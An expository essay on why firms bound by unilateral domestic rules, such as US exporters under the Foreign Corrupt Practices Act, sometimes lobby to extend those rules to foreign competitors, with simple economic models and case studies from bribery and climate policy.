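# Firms bound by domestic rules that push to extend them to foreign competitors

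## What the pattern is and the terms needed to follow it

When a government regulates its own companies but not their foreign competitors, the regulated companies usually fight the rule. Some later press for other countries to adopt it. For example, suppose a US aircraft maker and a European one are bidding for the same $1 billion order in Asia. The European firm offers a 20 percent bribe, which it calls an "agent's commission" and deducts from its taxable profit at home. The US firm would commit a crime by matching the offer, so it loses the order. After losing enough orders this way, its managers may decide that it would help them most to ask the US government to get the European firm's bribes banned too.

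The example is a composite of real parts. Since 1977, the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) has banned bribing foreign officials to win business. The U.S. National Export Strategy's chapter *Transnational Bribery* (1996) reported that European firms had offered commissions of 20 percent or more on an aircraft contract of that size. It also noted that more than half the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, let firms deduct foreign bribes as a business expense. At a tax rate of, say, 40 percent, a deductible $200 million bribe costs the firm $120 million and taxpayers in its home country $80 million.

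The US aircraft maker is a bound firm because it must obey a rule that its foreign competitors need not. The European bidder is an unbound rival. The rule is unilateral, meaning that a country imposes it without a matching commitment from others. Extension means bringing unbound rivals under the same or a similar rule. In *How foes become allies*, a study of three decades of US climate lobbying, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) write that firms that trade internationally and are subject to a unilateral rule may start to support policies that extend it to their rivals' jurisdictions. For instance, when Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers began to lobby for emission rules across Europe.

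How much a bound firm loses is harder to establish than the political debate suggests. The Senate Banking Committee conceded in *The International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* (1998) that nobody could calculate the losses from foreign bribery with certainty. The National Export Strategy had counted 139 contracts since mid-1994, worth $64 billion, that involved significant allegations of bribery by foreign firms. It estimated that US firms had lost 36 of them, worth about $11 billion. Two years later, the White House's *Statement by the President* (1998) put the losses at $30 billion a year, which seems to confuse losses with total contract value. Five months earlier, Eizenstat (1998), then an under secretary of state, had used almost the same number in *Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* for the value of all contracts subject to allegations in the previous year, whoever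 won them. All these figures come from a government that was arguing for a treaty.

### What a bound firm can do

Six courses are open to a bound firm, and it can follow several at once.

A firm bound by the rule can accept it, pay the cost of complying, compete on price and quality, and stay out of markets where it has no hope of winning that way. Compliance also changes the firm over time. Eizenstat credited the FCPA with pushing US companies to set up internal controls, audits and codes of conduct, and a company that has already paid for these gains less from returning to its old practices.

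A firm bound by a domestic rule can seek repeal, or it can leave the rule in place and seek an exemption or weak enforcement, which draws less attention. The 1977 and 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act were far more lenient toward existing coal plants than new ones. Vormedal and Meckling point out that, oddly, owners of old plants came to want more of this regulation because it held back newcomers.

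A firm can escape a domestic rule by moving abroad only if the rule stops applying once it moves. The FCPA applied to US companies and to any company with securities registered in the United States, so an exporter would have had to leave both the country and its stock market to escape it. A border charge is a fee on imports that matches the cost a domestic rule puts on home producers. It protects a firm's sales at home, but it would not have helped the aircraft maker, which was competing in Asia.

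The last option is to push for the rules to be extended to foreign competitors. This is slow and depends on foreign governments, many of which prefer the status quo. Whether it is more profitable than repeal depends on sunk costs, market shares and the odds of success.

Which course a firm takes depends on politics as well as profit. Meckling's *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) sorts corporate strategies by whether a rule would hurt or help the firm and how much regulatory pressure the firm perceives. A firm that expects to be worse off opposes the rule while the pressure is low. Once the pressure is high, it tends to hedge by backing a mild version to head off a harsh one. A firm that would gain may still keep quiet if the politics are hostile. Meckling and co-authors also argue that US states that force firms to absorb the cost of regulation can change what those firms want from national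 policy.

### Three uses of one argument

Firms taking most of these courses of action call for a "level playing field", meaning that competitors should face the same rules. This level-playing-field argument can support at least three different demands.

One response to a domestic rule that doesn't cover foreign competitors is "bind them too", which means extending the rule to those competitors. The Senate Banking Committee took this position in 1998 when it recommended the law implementing the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in the United States. The convention, signed in December 1997, obliged the main exporting countries to make foreign bribery a crime, and the committee expected it to go a long way towards letting US businesses compete on equal terms.

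Firms can also ask to be freed from the rule themselves. Repealing the FCPA would have put the two aircraft makers on equal terms in Asia just as surely, since both could then have paid bribes.

Another position is "do not bind us until they are bound". In 1997 the US Senate resolved that the country should not join a climate agreement that bound rich countries unless it also committed developing countries in the same period. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, power and car companies, rallied senators behind that resolution and, according to Vormedal and Meckling, blocked US ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. The demand resembles a call for extension, and a firm can mean it sincerely. It can also work as a veto, because a firm can insist on a treaty it expects never to be agreed.

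Governments use the third version on each other. Eizenstat urged the Senate to act quickly on the bribery convention because other countries would use American delay as an excuse to delay too. The French parliament went further and wrote the condition into its tax code. France would disallow the deduction for bribes only on contracts made in tax years that began after the convention took effect (OECD 1998).

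### Telling which one a firm means

A speech about fair competition is consistent with all three demands, so the evidence has to come from what the firm does. Vormedal and Meckling distinguish sincere support, where the policy matches the firm's economic interest, from strategic support, where the firm backs a policy it doesn't want because its preferred outcome looks unattainable. They first estimate the firm's interest, which for a power company means looking at how much coal it burns, and then check whether the firm takes the same position in different venues.

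Lobbying spending is one sign, but only when it is clear what the firm is lobbying for. In 2008 the Californian utility PG&E, which owned no coal plants and supported a federal cap on carbon emissions, spent over $27 million on lobbying. ExxonMobil, which opposed the cap, spent $27.4 million that year.

The bills and associations a firm backs are more telling. Several coal-heavy utilities and oil companies joined a coalition whose draft became a model for the main climate bill of 2009. But they made their support conditional on free emission permits, fought any auction of those permits, and stayed in trade associations that were working to defeat such legislation. PG&E and the nuclear operator Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate legislation.

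A firm's support for regulation is hardest to fake when the threat of strict domestic rules recedes. General Motors endorsed strict fuel-economy targets in 2011 under President Obama, sided with President Trump's rollback in 2019, and switched back shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election. Its fleet had one of the worst fuel economies in the industry throughout the fight over the rollback, which suggests that the 2019 position reflected its actual preference. Nine utilities, by contrast, challenged the Trump administration's weaker replacement for Obama's power-plant rule in court, though they could have accepted the looser rule and said nothing.

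These tests have limits because outsiders can only infer a firm's interest, and motives can be mixed. ExxonMobil lobbied against US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, when no federal carbon rule was in prospect. Its growing gas business stood to take customers from coal, which suggests its support was sincere, but the company also faced lawsuits and activist campaigns. Vormedal and Meckling describe its position as "partly strategic and partly sincere". Support for a treaty also doesn't always mean support for strict rules. *Market responses to global governance*, a study of European firms under the EU's carbon market, argues that firms can profit from an international agreement when it sustains lax policy at home. Many of those firms received their early permits free. They could sincerely want the treaty without wanting strict rules to spread, so the content of the agreement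 matters as much as the firm's sincerity.

### Raising rivals' costs, and bootleggers and Baptists

Economists already had two ideas for firms that welcome regulation, and extension is easy to confuse with both.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a firm can do better by raising its competitors' costs than by predatory pricing, which was the usual concern in antitrust. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and the rivals don't have to leave the market, because they cut their output when their costs rise, which lets the price rise at once. The paper's methods include boycotts, exclusive dealing, product standards and government regulation, and it notes that a mandatory standard may shut out rivals while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

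Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. A cost-raising move pays if it lifts the price the dominant firm can charge, at its existing output, by more than it lifts that firm's own average cost. Working through their set-up, the price rises by the increase in the fringe's marginal cost multiplied by

k = (1 − s)·e_s / [(1 − s)·e_s + e_d]

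where s is the dominant firm's market share, e_s is the elasticity of the fringe's supply (how strongly its output responds to price) and e_d is the elasticity of market demand. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, e_s is 2 and e_d is 1. Then k is one half. A regulation that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost lifts the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost goes up by less than that. If buyers would simply walk away at any higher price, k falls to zero and the move is pointless.

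In real cases, a firm's support for regulation tends to depend on how its technology differs from its competitors'. In England, large textile producers with steam-powered mills supported the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour, because smaller water-powered mills relied on it more. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) argues that climate regulation likewise moves market share towards the firms that can adjust cheaply. Exelon, which generated over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, expected a net gain from the 2009 climate bill equal to 36 percent of its operating income.

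A firm that sets out to raise rivals' costs is trying to gain a cost advantage. A firm bound by a domestic rule already has a cost disadvantage against its foreign rivals, and in the simplest case, extending the rule to them only restores parity. In the model, extension leaves the bound firm's own cost unchanged, and any increase in its rivals' costs makes it better off than before, though repeal might have helped it more. The two strategies overlap when the bound firm has had years to learn how to comply cheaply and its rivals must start from nothing. Extension then gives the bound firm a cost advantage, and a critic can fairly call the campaign an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

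The other idea, about coalitions, comes from Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle became a government economist in 1976, expecting to teach regulators about needless costs, and found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competition for a day. The moral campaign gives a public justification for a law that profits the self-interested group. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called this a "perhaps novel but crude" theory, and it is loose enough to fit almost any law that both idealists and businesses support.

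Campaigns for extension often have Baptists. In the bribery case one was Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. But a bound firm asks others to obey a rule it already follows, whereas the bootlegger profits by breaking a Sunday law that others obey. The unbound rivals may not lose from extension. Transparency International's *OECD Council Agrees to Recommend Ending Tax Deductibility of Bribes* (1996) described bribe-paying companies as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each pays because the others do and all would be better off if none did. On that account, a ban that takes effect everywhere at once can leave every exporter richer, an outcome that neither Salop and Scheffman's predator nor Yandle's bootlegger would want for its competitors.

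### How a rule crosses a border

A bound firm cannot regulate a foreign competitor, so it needs some government to do it. There are four main routes, and the campaign against foreign bribery used all of them.

A treaty commits governments to act together. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, for example, obliged each party to make bribing foreign officials a crime under its own law and to submit to regular reviews by the others. This makes them less afraid of acting first, but a treaty also needs the consent of countries whose exporters are doing well without it.

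Countries can also pass parallel national laws without a treaty. In 1996 the OECD recommended that its members reconsider the tax deduction for bribes. Norway ended its deduction that December, and Denmark and Portugal followed at the start of 1998. Parallel laws can differ in ways that matter to a competitor. The Dutch law, for example, disallowed the deduction only after a criminal court had found an offence.

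Conditions on market access require foreign firms to follow a rule or risk losing something they want to keep, such as customers, finance or contracts. In 1996 the World Bank amended its rules so that it could blacklist companies that used bribes to get into projects it paid for. The US government took a similar but smaller step. US firms had complained that foreign-owned competitors could get American diplomats to lobby for their bids while a parent company abroad kept paying bribes. The government said it would give that help only if the parent and its affiliates paid no bribes on the deal.

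Extraterritorial enforcement applies a country's law to conduct abroad, including conduct by foreign firms. The 1998 US law let prosecutors charge a foreign company over a bribe to a foreign official if the company took any step towards it while on US territory, and the Senate Banking Committee wanted courts to read that link broadly. A country can enforce its law this way without other governments agreeing to the rule, but it needs some connection to the case. US prosecutors still could not charge a European firm that had no securities registered in the United States and arranged and paid its bribe entirely outside the country.

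## When a regulated firm gains more from extending a rule than from repealing it

A firm bound by a domestic rule would usually like the rule repealed, and it would also like the rule extended to its foreign competitor. A simple two-firm model gives a rough estimate of how much each outcome is worth to the firm.

A home firm and a foreign firm make the same product and sell it in the same market. Each decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Both firms start with the same cost per unit. Then the home government introduces a rule that raises the home firm's cost per unit. The home firm cuts its output, the price rises a little, and the foreign firm produces more.

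In symbols, the price is a − q1 − q2, where q1 is the home firm's output, q2 is the foreign firm's and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to make. The rule adds t1 to the home firm's unit cost and t2 to the foreign firm's. The home firm's profit is

(a − q1 − q2 − c − t1) · q1

Its best response to the rival's output is q1 = (a − c − t1 − q2)/2, and the foreign firm's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

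q1 = (a − c − 2·t1 + t2)/3

At that output, the home firm's margin on each unit also equals q1, so its profit is q1 squared. With no rule, its output is (a − c)/3. If the rule binds only the home firm, its output falls to (a − c − 2·t1)/3. The home firm's own cost affects its output twice as much as its rival's cost does, because a rise in the rival's cost helps the home firm only by making the rival produce less.

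Suppose that a − c is 90 and the rule costs the home firm 12 per unit.

| Situation | Home firm's profit | Foreign firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 900 | 900 |
| Rule binds only the home firm | 484 | 1,156 |
| Both firms pay 12 | 676 | 676 |
| Home firm pays 12, foreign firm pays 30 | 1,024 | 196 |

Since t2 has a plus sign in the formula, a bound firm gains from extension however small its rival's extra cost. But it does better than it would with no rule only if t2 is more than twice t1. If both firms pay 12, the home firm recovers less than half of the profit it lost to the rule. Its profit returns to 900 if the rival pays 24 instead, and rises above 900 if the rival pays more.

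A firm can therefore oppose a treaty before its own government acts and support the same treaty afterwards. A treaty that costs both firms 12 cuts an unregulated home firm's profit from 900 to 676, so the firm opposes it. Once a domestic rule has cut that profit to 484, the treaty raises it to 676. Genovese (2019) argues that the cost of cutting pollution affects an industry's view of climate agreements mainly when the industry is exposed to trade, because heavy polluters that trade a lot are less able to absorb regulation. In the two-firm model, exposure to trade can lead a firm to support or oppose the treaty, depending on whether its own country has already regulated it.

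Complying with a rule can cost a rival more than twice what it costs the home firm if the home firm has newer plants or a head start on the technology. This may have happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, since some producers were better placed than others to make substitutes.

The "more than twice" condition also applies only to a market with two firms. Kennard finds the same threshold in a model where two firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker who then sets the level of regulation. With N firms, her proofs imply that a firm gains from a rule binding all of them if its rivals' average compliance cost is more than N/(N − 1) times its own, or 1.11 times in a market of ten. If the rule binds only five domestic firms out of the ten, the other four domestic firms' costs must average more than 2.5 times its own. A firm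 that is slightly better than average at complying may therefore lose from a domestic rule and gain from a global one.

### The odds of repeal and of extension

With equal compliance costs, the home firm gains 192 from extension (676 minus 484) and 416 from repeal (900 minus 484). If the two campaigns cost the same, extension has the higher expected gain only if repeal is less than about 46 percent as likely to succeed as extension. For example, a firm that sees a 30 percent chance of a treaty extending the rule should lobby for repeal unless it thinks repeal has less than about a 14 percent chance.

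Heavier rules make repeal more attractive. When both firms would pay the same cost t, the 46 percent becomes

[2(a − c) − 3t] / [4(a − c − t)]

which is close to one half for a very light rule and falls to 37.5 percent if t is 30. Unequal costs matter more. If the foreign firm would have to pay 30 to the home firm's 12, extension gains the home firm 540, and repeal is the better bet only if it is at least 1.3 times as likely.

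Delay makes extension less attractive, because treaties are slow. Suppose extension would take ten years longer than repeal and the firm discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. The gain of 192 is then worth about 74, and the firm should prefer extension only if repeal is less than 18 percent as likely as extension. If the two cost the same, a firm has a strong reason to pick extension mainly when repeal has almost no chance, as was the case for US exporters bound by the FCPA.

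The chance of success doesn't have to be high. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected all the federal energy legislation of the 110th US Congress (2007–2008) and the energy industry's lobbying. She estimated a model in which firms choose how much to spend to make a policy more or less likely. Spending had a very small effect on whether a policy passed. A shorter account, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), puts the increase at 0.05 percent. The average return was still over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the firms. Treaties are harder to influence than energy bills, but a large enough payoff could still justify paying for a campaign that will probably fail, or for campaigns for repeal and extension at once.

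### After the home firm has paid to comply

So far the rule has added to the cost of every unit. Many rules instead require a large payment at the start, for equipment, training or a redesigned product. Suppose the home firm has made that payment and its running costs are back at c. Its yearly profit is 900 again, and repeal would gain it nothing, since it can't recover what it spent. If the rule would add 12 to the foreign firm's running costs, extending it would raise the home firm's yearly profit to 1,156.

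Extension can become worth more to the home firm than repeal well before its running costs fall all the way back to c. If complying still costs the home firm 4 per unit and would cost the rival 12, repeal is worth 153 to the home firm and extension 235. This meets the "more than twice" condition, because 12 is more than twice the home firm's remaining cost of 4.

But if the rival can also buy the equipment once and go back to its old running costs, the price and both firms' outputs will return to where they were. The home firm then gains only while its rival is adjusting, unless the cost of the equipment drives the rival out of the market. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) make the general point in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that the cost of the last units produced is what moves the price. A cost that doesn't vary with output can therefore hurt a rival badly without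 helping anyone else.

American power companies offer good evidence that sunk costs weaken the demand for repeal. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited power plants' emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants, and most plants had to comply by April 2016. The industry fought the rule in court. But by 2018, with the pollution controls already installed and running, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents investor-owned utilities, and other trade groups were asking the EPA to keep the rule, according to E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*. American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others said they could not recoup the money they had spent, Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reported. EEI later put the industry's investment at more than $18 billion in *EEI Commends EPA for Restoring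 the Appropriate and Necessary Determination for MATS* (2023).

In the model, a firm with sunk costs is indifferent to repeal, but the utilities actively opposed it. According to their letter, which the Edison Electric Institute (2020) signed with other power associations, many of the plants were going through rate reviews, in which regulators decide what a utility may charge. This may explain the opposition, because a utility can probably justify charging customers for equipment more easily if the law still requires it. The case provides little evidence about extension, because these companies were not asking for foreign power plants to follow the rule.

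### The rival lobbies too

When both firms pay 12, the home firm gains 192 from extension, but the foreign firm loses 480. In a paper with Schwartz, Salop and Scheffman consider a regulator that sides with whichever group would pay more to get its way. That regulator would side with the foreign firm. Raising the foreign firm's cost further wouldn't change this outcome in this example. At 51 per unit, the foreign firm stops producing, and its loss of 1,156 still exceeds the home firm's gain of 1,037.

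The home firm would win the same contest over repeal, because it gains 416 and the foreign firm loses only 256, the extra profit it made while its competitor was bound by the rule. A foreign rival thus has a reason to defend a rule that it doesn't have to obey.

Real politics is less like an auction because the home firm mostly lobbies its own government and the foreign firm lobbies another, so the outcome depends a lot on what the governments can offer or threaten. Salop and colleagues note that a group expecting to lose may not bother to spend, and then the winner pays much less than the fight would have cost. They also expect rules that burden potential entrants to meet less resistance than rules that burden established firms, which have already sunk money into the industry and have more to lose. By that reasoning, a firm should find it easier to get a rule extended before foreign competitors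 have built their factories.

Helping the foreign firm comply can weaken both its opposition to extending the rule and the home firm's support for it. If technical aid cuts the foreign firm's compliance cost from 30 to 12, its loss from extension falls from 960 to 480, but the home firm's gain also falls, from 540 to 192. Kennard shows that helping a high-cost firm can reduce its competitor's support for regulation so much that the policymaker chooses a weaker rule.

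This conflict between firms doesn't arise with every kind of rule. Maggi and Ossa (2020), in *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, distinguish rules about how a firm makes a product, such as limits on factory pollution, from rules about the product itself. In their model, producers in each country want looser production rules at home and tighter ones everywhere else, so lobbies on different sides of an international negotiation oppose each other. A product standard usually applies to everyone who sells in the country, including importers, so producers everywhere gain when a country loosens it, and they lobby on the same side. The published version, *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), concludes that strong lobbies can push agreements on product standards into excessive deregulation. The bound firms discussed here are mostly subject to production rules, or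 to rules of conduct like the ban on bribery.

A government may join a treaty even when business opposes it. Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model governments that first decide whether to join a treaty and then choose how much to emit, while business and environmental lobbies offer them money to influence their emissions. A stronger business lobby makes the treaty larger. Joining commits the government to deeper cuts, so business will pay more to soften them, and a government that values the money has a reason to join. If the lobbies instead pay to influence the decision to join, a stronger business lobby makes the treaty smaller. The countries in this model are identical and don't trade, so no firm has a foreign competitor to bind. The model is relevant to whether foreign governments might agree to a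 treaty that their firms dislike, but it doesn't explain why a bound firm would ask for one.

### Where the two-firm model stops fitting

The two firms sell identical goods to the same buyers. If they sold in separate markets, extending the rule would not help the home firm. If their markets partly overlapped, extension would help it, but by less than when they compete fully. Suppose an extra unit from the foreign firm lowers the home firm's price only half as much as an extra unit from the home firm does. Then the home firm gains more from extension than from repeal only if the foreign firm's compliance cost is more than four times the home firm's.

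Most industries also have more than one home firm, and each can leave the lobbying to the others. Suppose five equal firms would share a total gain of 192 and a campaign costs 60. The group would come out ahead, but each firm's share is only about 38, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A trade association can split the cost among its members, but they may disagree about what to ask for. Firms with low compliance costs may want extension while the others still want repeal.

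Multinationals often have interests both at home and abroad. If the home firm's owners also held a stake in the foreign firm, and the two firms competed as before, extending the rule would benefit those owners only if that stake were below 40 percent. Some multinationals may even prefer that the rule apply only at home. In Kennard's model, a firm that buys components abroad gains when regulation raises the price of components made at home, because its competitor has to buy them.

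A multinational may have to obey several countries' rules at once, and its main complaint may be that the rules differ, since it has to pay for separate designs and procedures. Maggi and Mrázová, in *Harmonization...What Else?*, study firms that bear fixed costs of this kind and find that countries can end up with the same product standard without any agreement. A multinational in this position might be happy with one weak rule everywhere.

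The model also holds demand fixed. If extending the rule lowered what buyers would pay by more than 12 per unit, the home firm would do worse than when the rule bound it alone. A rule that made the product safer or more trusted could raise what buyers would pay.

Regulation can raise profits even when all firms' costs rise equally. Salop and colleagues show this for an industry whose firms are too small to influence the price. If a rule adds more to the cost of the last units produced than to average cost, all the firms cut output, the price rises and each can earn more, much as they would in a cartel. The model treats every burden as money per unit, which suits a rule requiring pollution filters better than one that delays a firm, such as a required safety test before it can release an AI system.

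### Tests on real firms

The closest test of these ideas concerns the 2009 US climate bill. Kennard started with 8,216 listed US companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and had publicly endorsed it. To estimate how much the bill would cost each company's competitors, she calculated the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power, and separately the share in areas with coal reserves. She compared companies, controlling for size, market share and other traits. Missing data reduced the samples to about 2,700 companies for the coal-reserve measure and 531 for the coal-power measure.

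Companies whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a rise of about 70 percent in the probability of support, from a base rate of under 1 percent. A company's own location in a coal-heavy area made no clear difference. These are correlations, and location is a crude guide to a company's costs, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies care more about relative than absolute costs.

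Individual firms fit the pattern too. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, backed the 2009 bill. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on a mostly coal-burning utility, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. In Colorado, the power company Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule was much harder on competitors with old gas plants, and joined a successful campaign for a stricter version in 2007.

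All of this evidence concerns firms hoping to gain on domestic competitors. When Kennard looked at foreign competition, the link between competitors' costs and support for the bill seemed to weaken in industries with the most imports, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the tests support the general idea that firms back rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, but they don't show firms bound by a rule choosing between repealing and extending it.

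A firm that would gain more from extending a rule may also fail to get it extended. *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes a study by Meng and Ashwin Rode that estimated which companies would win or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill. They matched stock prices to a betting market on whether the bill would pass, and checked whose prices rose when passage looked more likely. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. But the losers' money had more effect, and lobbying overall cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent. If the same is true of treaties, a bound firm would have to outspend the foreign firms resisting extension just to match their influence. The 46 percent threshold assumes equal spending on repeal and extension,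 so it would then make extension look more worthwhile than it is.

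## How US exporters came to back a treaty against foreign bribery

US exporters spent most of the 1980s trying to weaken the FCPA and much of the 1990s trying to get other countries to adopt a similar law. Many of the same trade associations took part in both campaigns. They turned to a treaty largely because they had failed to change the law at home, but that doesn't explain why powerful companies couldn't loosen a law they disliked, or why foreign governments gave up an arrangement that helped their own exporters.

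### A law that came out of Watergate

Investigators looking into President Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign found that large companies had made illegal donations from secret funds. Some companies had also used such funds to pay foreign officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, offered leniency to companies that came forward. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) reports that about 435 of them admitted to questionable foreign payments totalling more than $300 million. The aircraft maker Lockheed, which had recently needed a $250 million government-backed loan to avoid bankruptcy, had paid at least $1 million to Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and $1.7 million to Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka.

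President Ford wanted only to require companies to disclose foreign bribes, because his administration thought a criminal ban would be unenforceable. Congress instead passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which President Carter signed in December 1977. The act banned giving anything of value to a foreign official, party or candidate to win or keep business. It also required companies with registered securities to keep accurate books, which made it harder to hide a bribery fund.

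Scholars disagree about why Congress banned foreign bribery. Davis (2012), in *Why Does the United States Regulate Foreign Bribery*, thinks it mainly wanted to make a moral statement, since a criminal ban condemns bribery and a disclosure rule does not. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, gives more weight to the Cold War. Senator Frank Church, who led hearings on the bribes, said his concern was foreign policy, not morality. The bribes had embarrassed friendly governments and supported the Soviet claim that capitalism was corrupt.

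Neither motive had much to do with exports. The House committee that approved the bill did consider exports, but it expected US firms to compete well enough without bribes. It had heard testimony that some companies paid bribes to beat other American companies, which a US law could stop without help from other countries.

Foreign competitors remained free to bribe. Almost no other OECD country prohibited it, and many, including France, Germany, Australia and Sweden, made bribes tax-deductible. Some officials defended this as a way to level the playing field. Brewster quotes a conversation in which a senior French official said that French arms makers had to pay bribes to compete with American firms that received large subsidies from the Pentagon and the US Export-Import Bank.

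### The campaign to weaken the law

Businesses began complaining almost at once. In 1978 Carter promised that the Justice Department would explain how it meant to enforce the FCPA, but the promise satisfied few critics. A White House task force on obstacles to exports then estimated that the law was costing the country $1 billion a year in lost trade. Its draft report, leaked in June 1979, proposed severely weakening the law and taking enforcement away from the SEC. Officials at the SEC and the Justice Department blamed business lobbying for the draft, House Democrats attacked it, and the task force dropped the proposals.

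Companies mostly wanted changes that would have had a similar effect to repeal, though few asked for repeal itself. They came closest to getting those changes with a bill that Senator John Chafee introduced in 1981. Under the FCPA, a company was liable if it paid an agent and had "reason to know" that the agent would pass the money on as a bribe. The bill would have dropped that test, loosened the bookkeeping rules and removed the SEC from enforcement. Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, said he would prefer repealing the bribery ban to adopting these changes. An executive of the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, testifying for the National Association of Manufacturers, asked Congress to let the President suspend the ban.

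Chafee's bill also called for a treaty. Its text, reprinted in *Appendix II* (1982), describes corrupt payments as a problem that "demands an international approach" and directs the President to seek agreements with other countries. By supporting the bill, a company could therefore back both a weaker law and a treaty.

The Senate passed an amended version by voice vote in November 1981, but the bill stalled in the House because Timothy Wirth, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for it, refused to send it to the floor. *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984) records that Chafee's supporters brought it back in 1983. Others tried to attach similar changes to trade bills that went through a friendlier committee. In 1987 six associations formed the Business Coalition on Trade, whose main demands included relaxing the FCPA.

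Congress finally amended the law in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, largely adopting the House's version. It replaced the "reason to know" test with a knowledge test, but a company still could not escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The amended law allowed small payments for routine official actions, reasonable promotional expenses and payments that were legal under the written law of the official's country. It also limited criminal liability for bad bookkeeping to deliberate violations and preserved the SEC's role.

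The act also directed the President to negotiate an agreement with the other members of the OECD and report back. Some lobbyists had wanted the President to be able to suspend the bribery ban if the talks failed. Congress left out this power, which would have given companies a reason to hope for failure.

### What the ban cost exporters

Nobody in the debate had a good estimate of the exports at stake. Even if the task force's estimate of $1 billion was correct, it was small compared with the trade deficit, which gave the complaint its political force and reached $148.5 billion in 1985.

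The best-known evidence came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It sent questionnaires to 250 companies chosen at random from the Fortune 1000 list of large industrial firms, according to FCPA Professor's *The 1981 GAO Report* (2010). Over 30 percent of the respondents with foreign business said the bribery ban had caused US companies to lose sales. About 55 percent of all respondents thought the accounting rules cost more than they were worth. Gutterman, relying on press coverage, describes the 55 percent as opponents of both the ban and the accounting rules, which overstates opposition to the ban. GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981) advised Congress to closely monitor efforts to reach an international agreement.

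Other officials thought that banning foreign bribery did little harm to American exporters. The SEC had tentatively concluded in 1976 that ending the payments would not seriously affect American firms' ability to compete. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the FCPA, argued in 1981 that it had reduced bribery without hurting exports. Both sides relied on companies with a stake in the answer. GAO asked companies about a law that many of them wanted to change, and the SEC relied on companies that had just confessed to bribery and hoped for leniency.

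The numbers grew in the 1990s, but the method did not improve much. Commerce Secretary Mickey Kantor said in 1996 that firms offering bribes were winning 80 percent of the contracts concerned. Lady (2021), in *The United States' Global Campaign Against Foreign Bribery*, points out that such claims assume that an American firm would otherwise have won and that American firms had themselves stopped bribing. Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Companies Outbribe Each Other Overseas* (1982) provides some evidence against the second assumption. It described 54 Justice Department investigations into alleged bribery by US companies since the FCPA took effect. Some of the competition in these cases was between American firms, as the headline suggests.

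Brewster concludes that the law's cost to business before 1997 was probably low to moderate, because prosecutors brought few cases and settled them cheaply. A company that obeyed the law scrupulously could still have lost a lot.

### Bribery as a prisoner's dilemma

A treaty can appeal to firms that bribe as well as to firms that can't. Suppose two equally good firms are bidding for a contract that will earn the winner $100 million. A bribe costs $20 million, paid only if the firm wins, and secures the contract if the other firm doesn't bribe. If both firms bribe, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

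| | Rival doesn't bribe | Rival bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't bribe | 50 | 0 |
| Firm bribes | 80 | 40 |

Each of two competing firms does better by bribing, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither bribed. Transparency International described this prisoner's dilemma in 1996, and a ban on bribery by both firms solves it.

The FCPA bound the American firm but not its rival, so the American firm's expected profit fell to zero and its rival's rose to $80 million. Repealing the law would restore the American firm's expected profit to $40 million, but a treaty binding both firms would raise it to $50 million. So a firm bound by a bribery ban should prefer extending the ban to its competitors over repealing it, if both are equally likely. Firms bound by pollution rules often prefer repeal, but a universal ban on bribery saves every firm the cost of the bribes.

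This account implies that US companies would have put most of their effort into a treaty from the start. They complained early on that the United States had acted alone, but they mostly lobbied to weaken the law. They may have doubted that they could get a treaty, while a change in US law needed only Congress and the President. United Nations talks on a treaty had collapsed in 1979, and other countries had refused to discuss bribery in trade negotiations.

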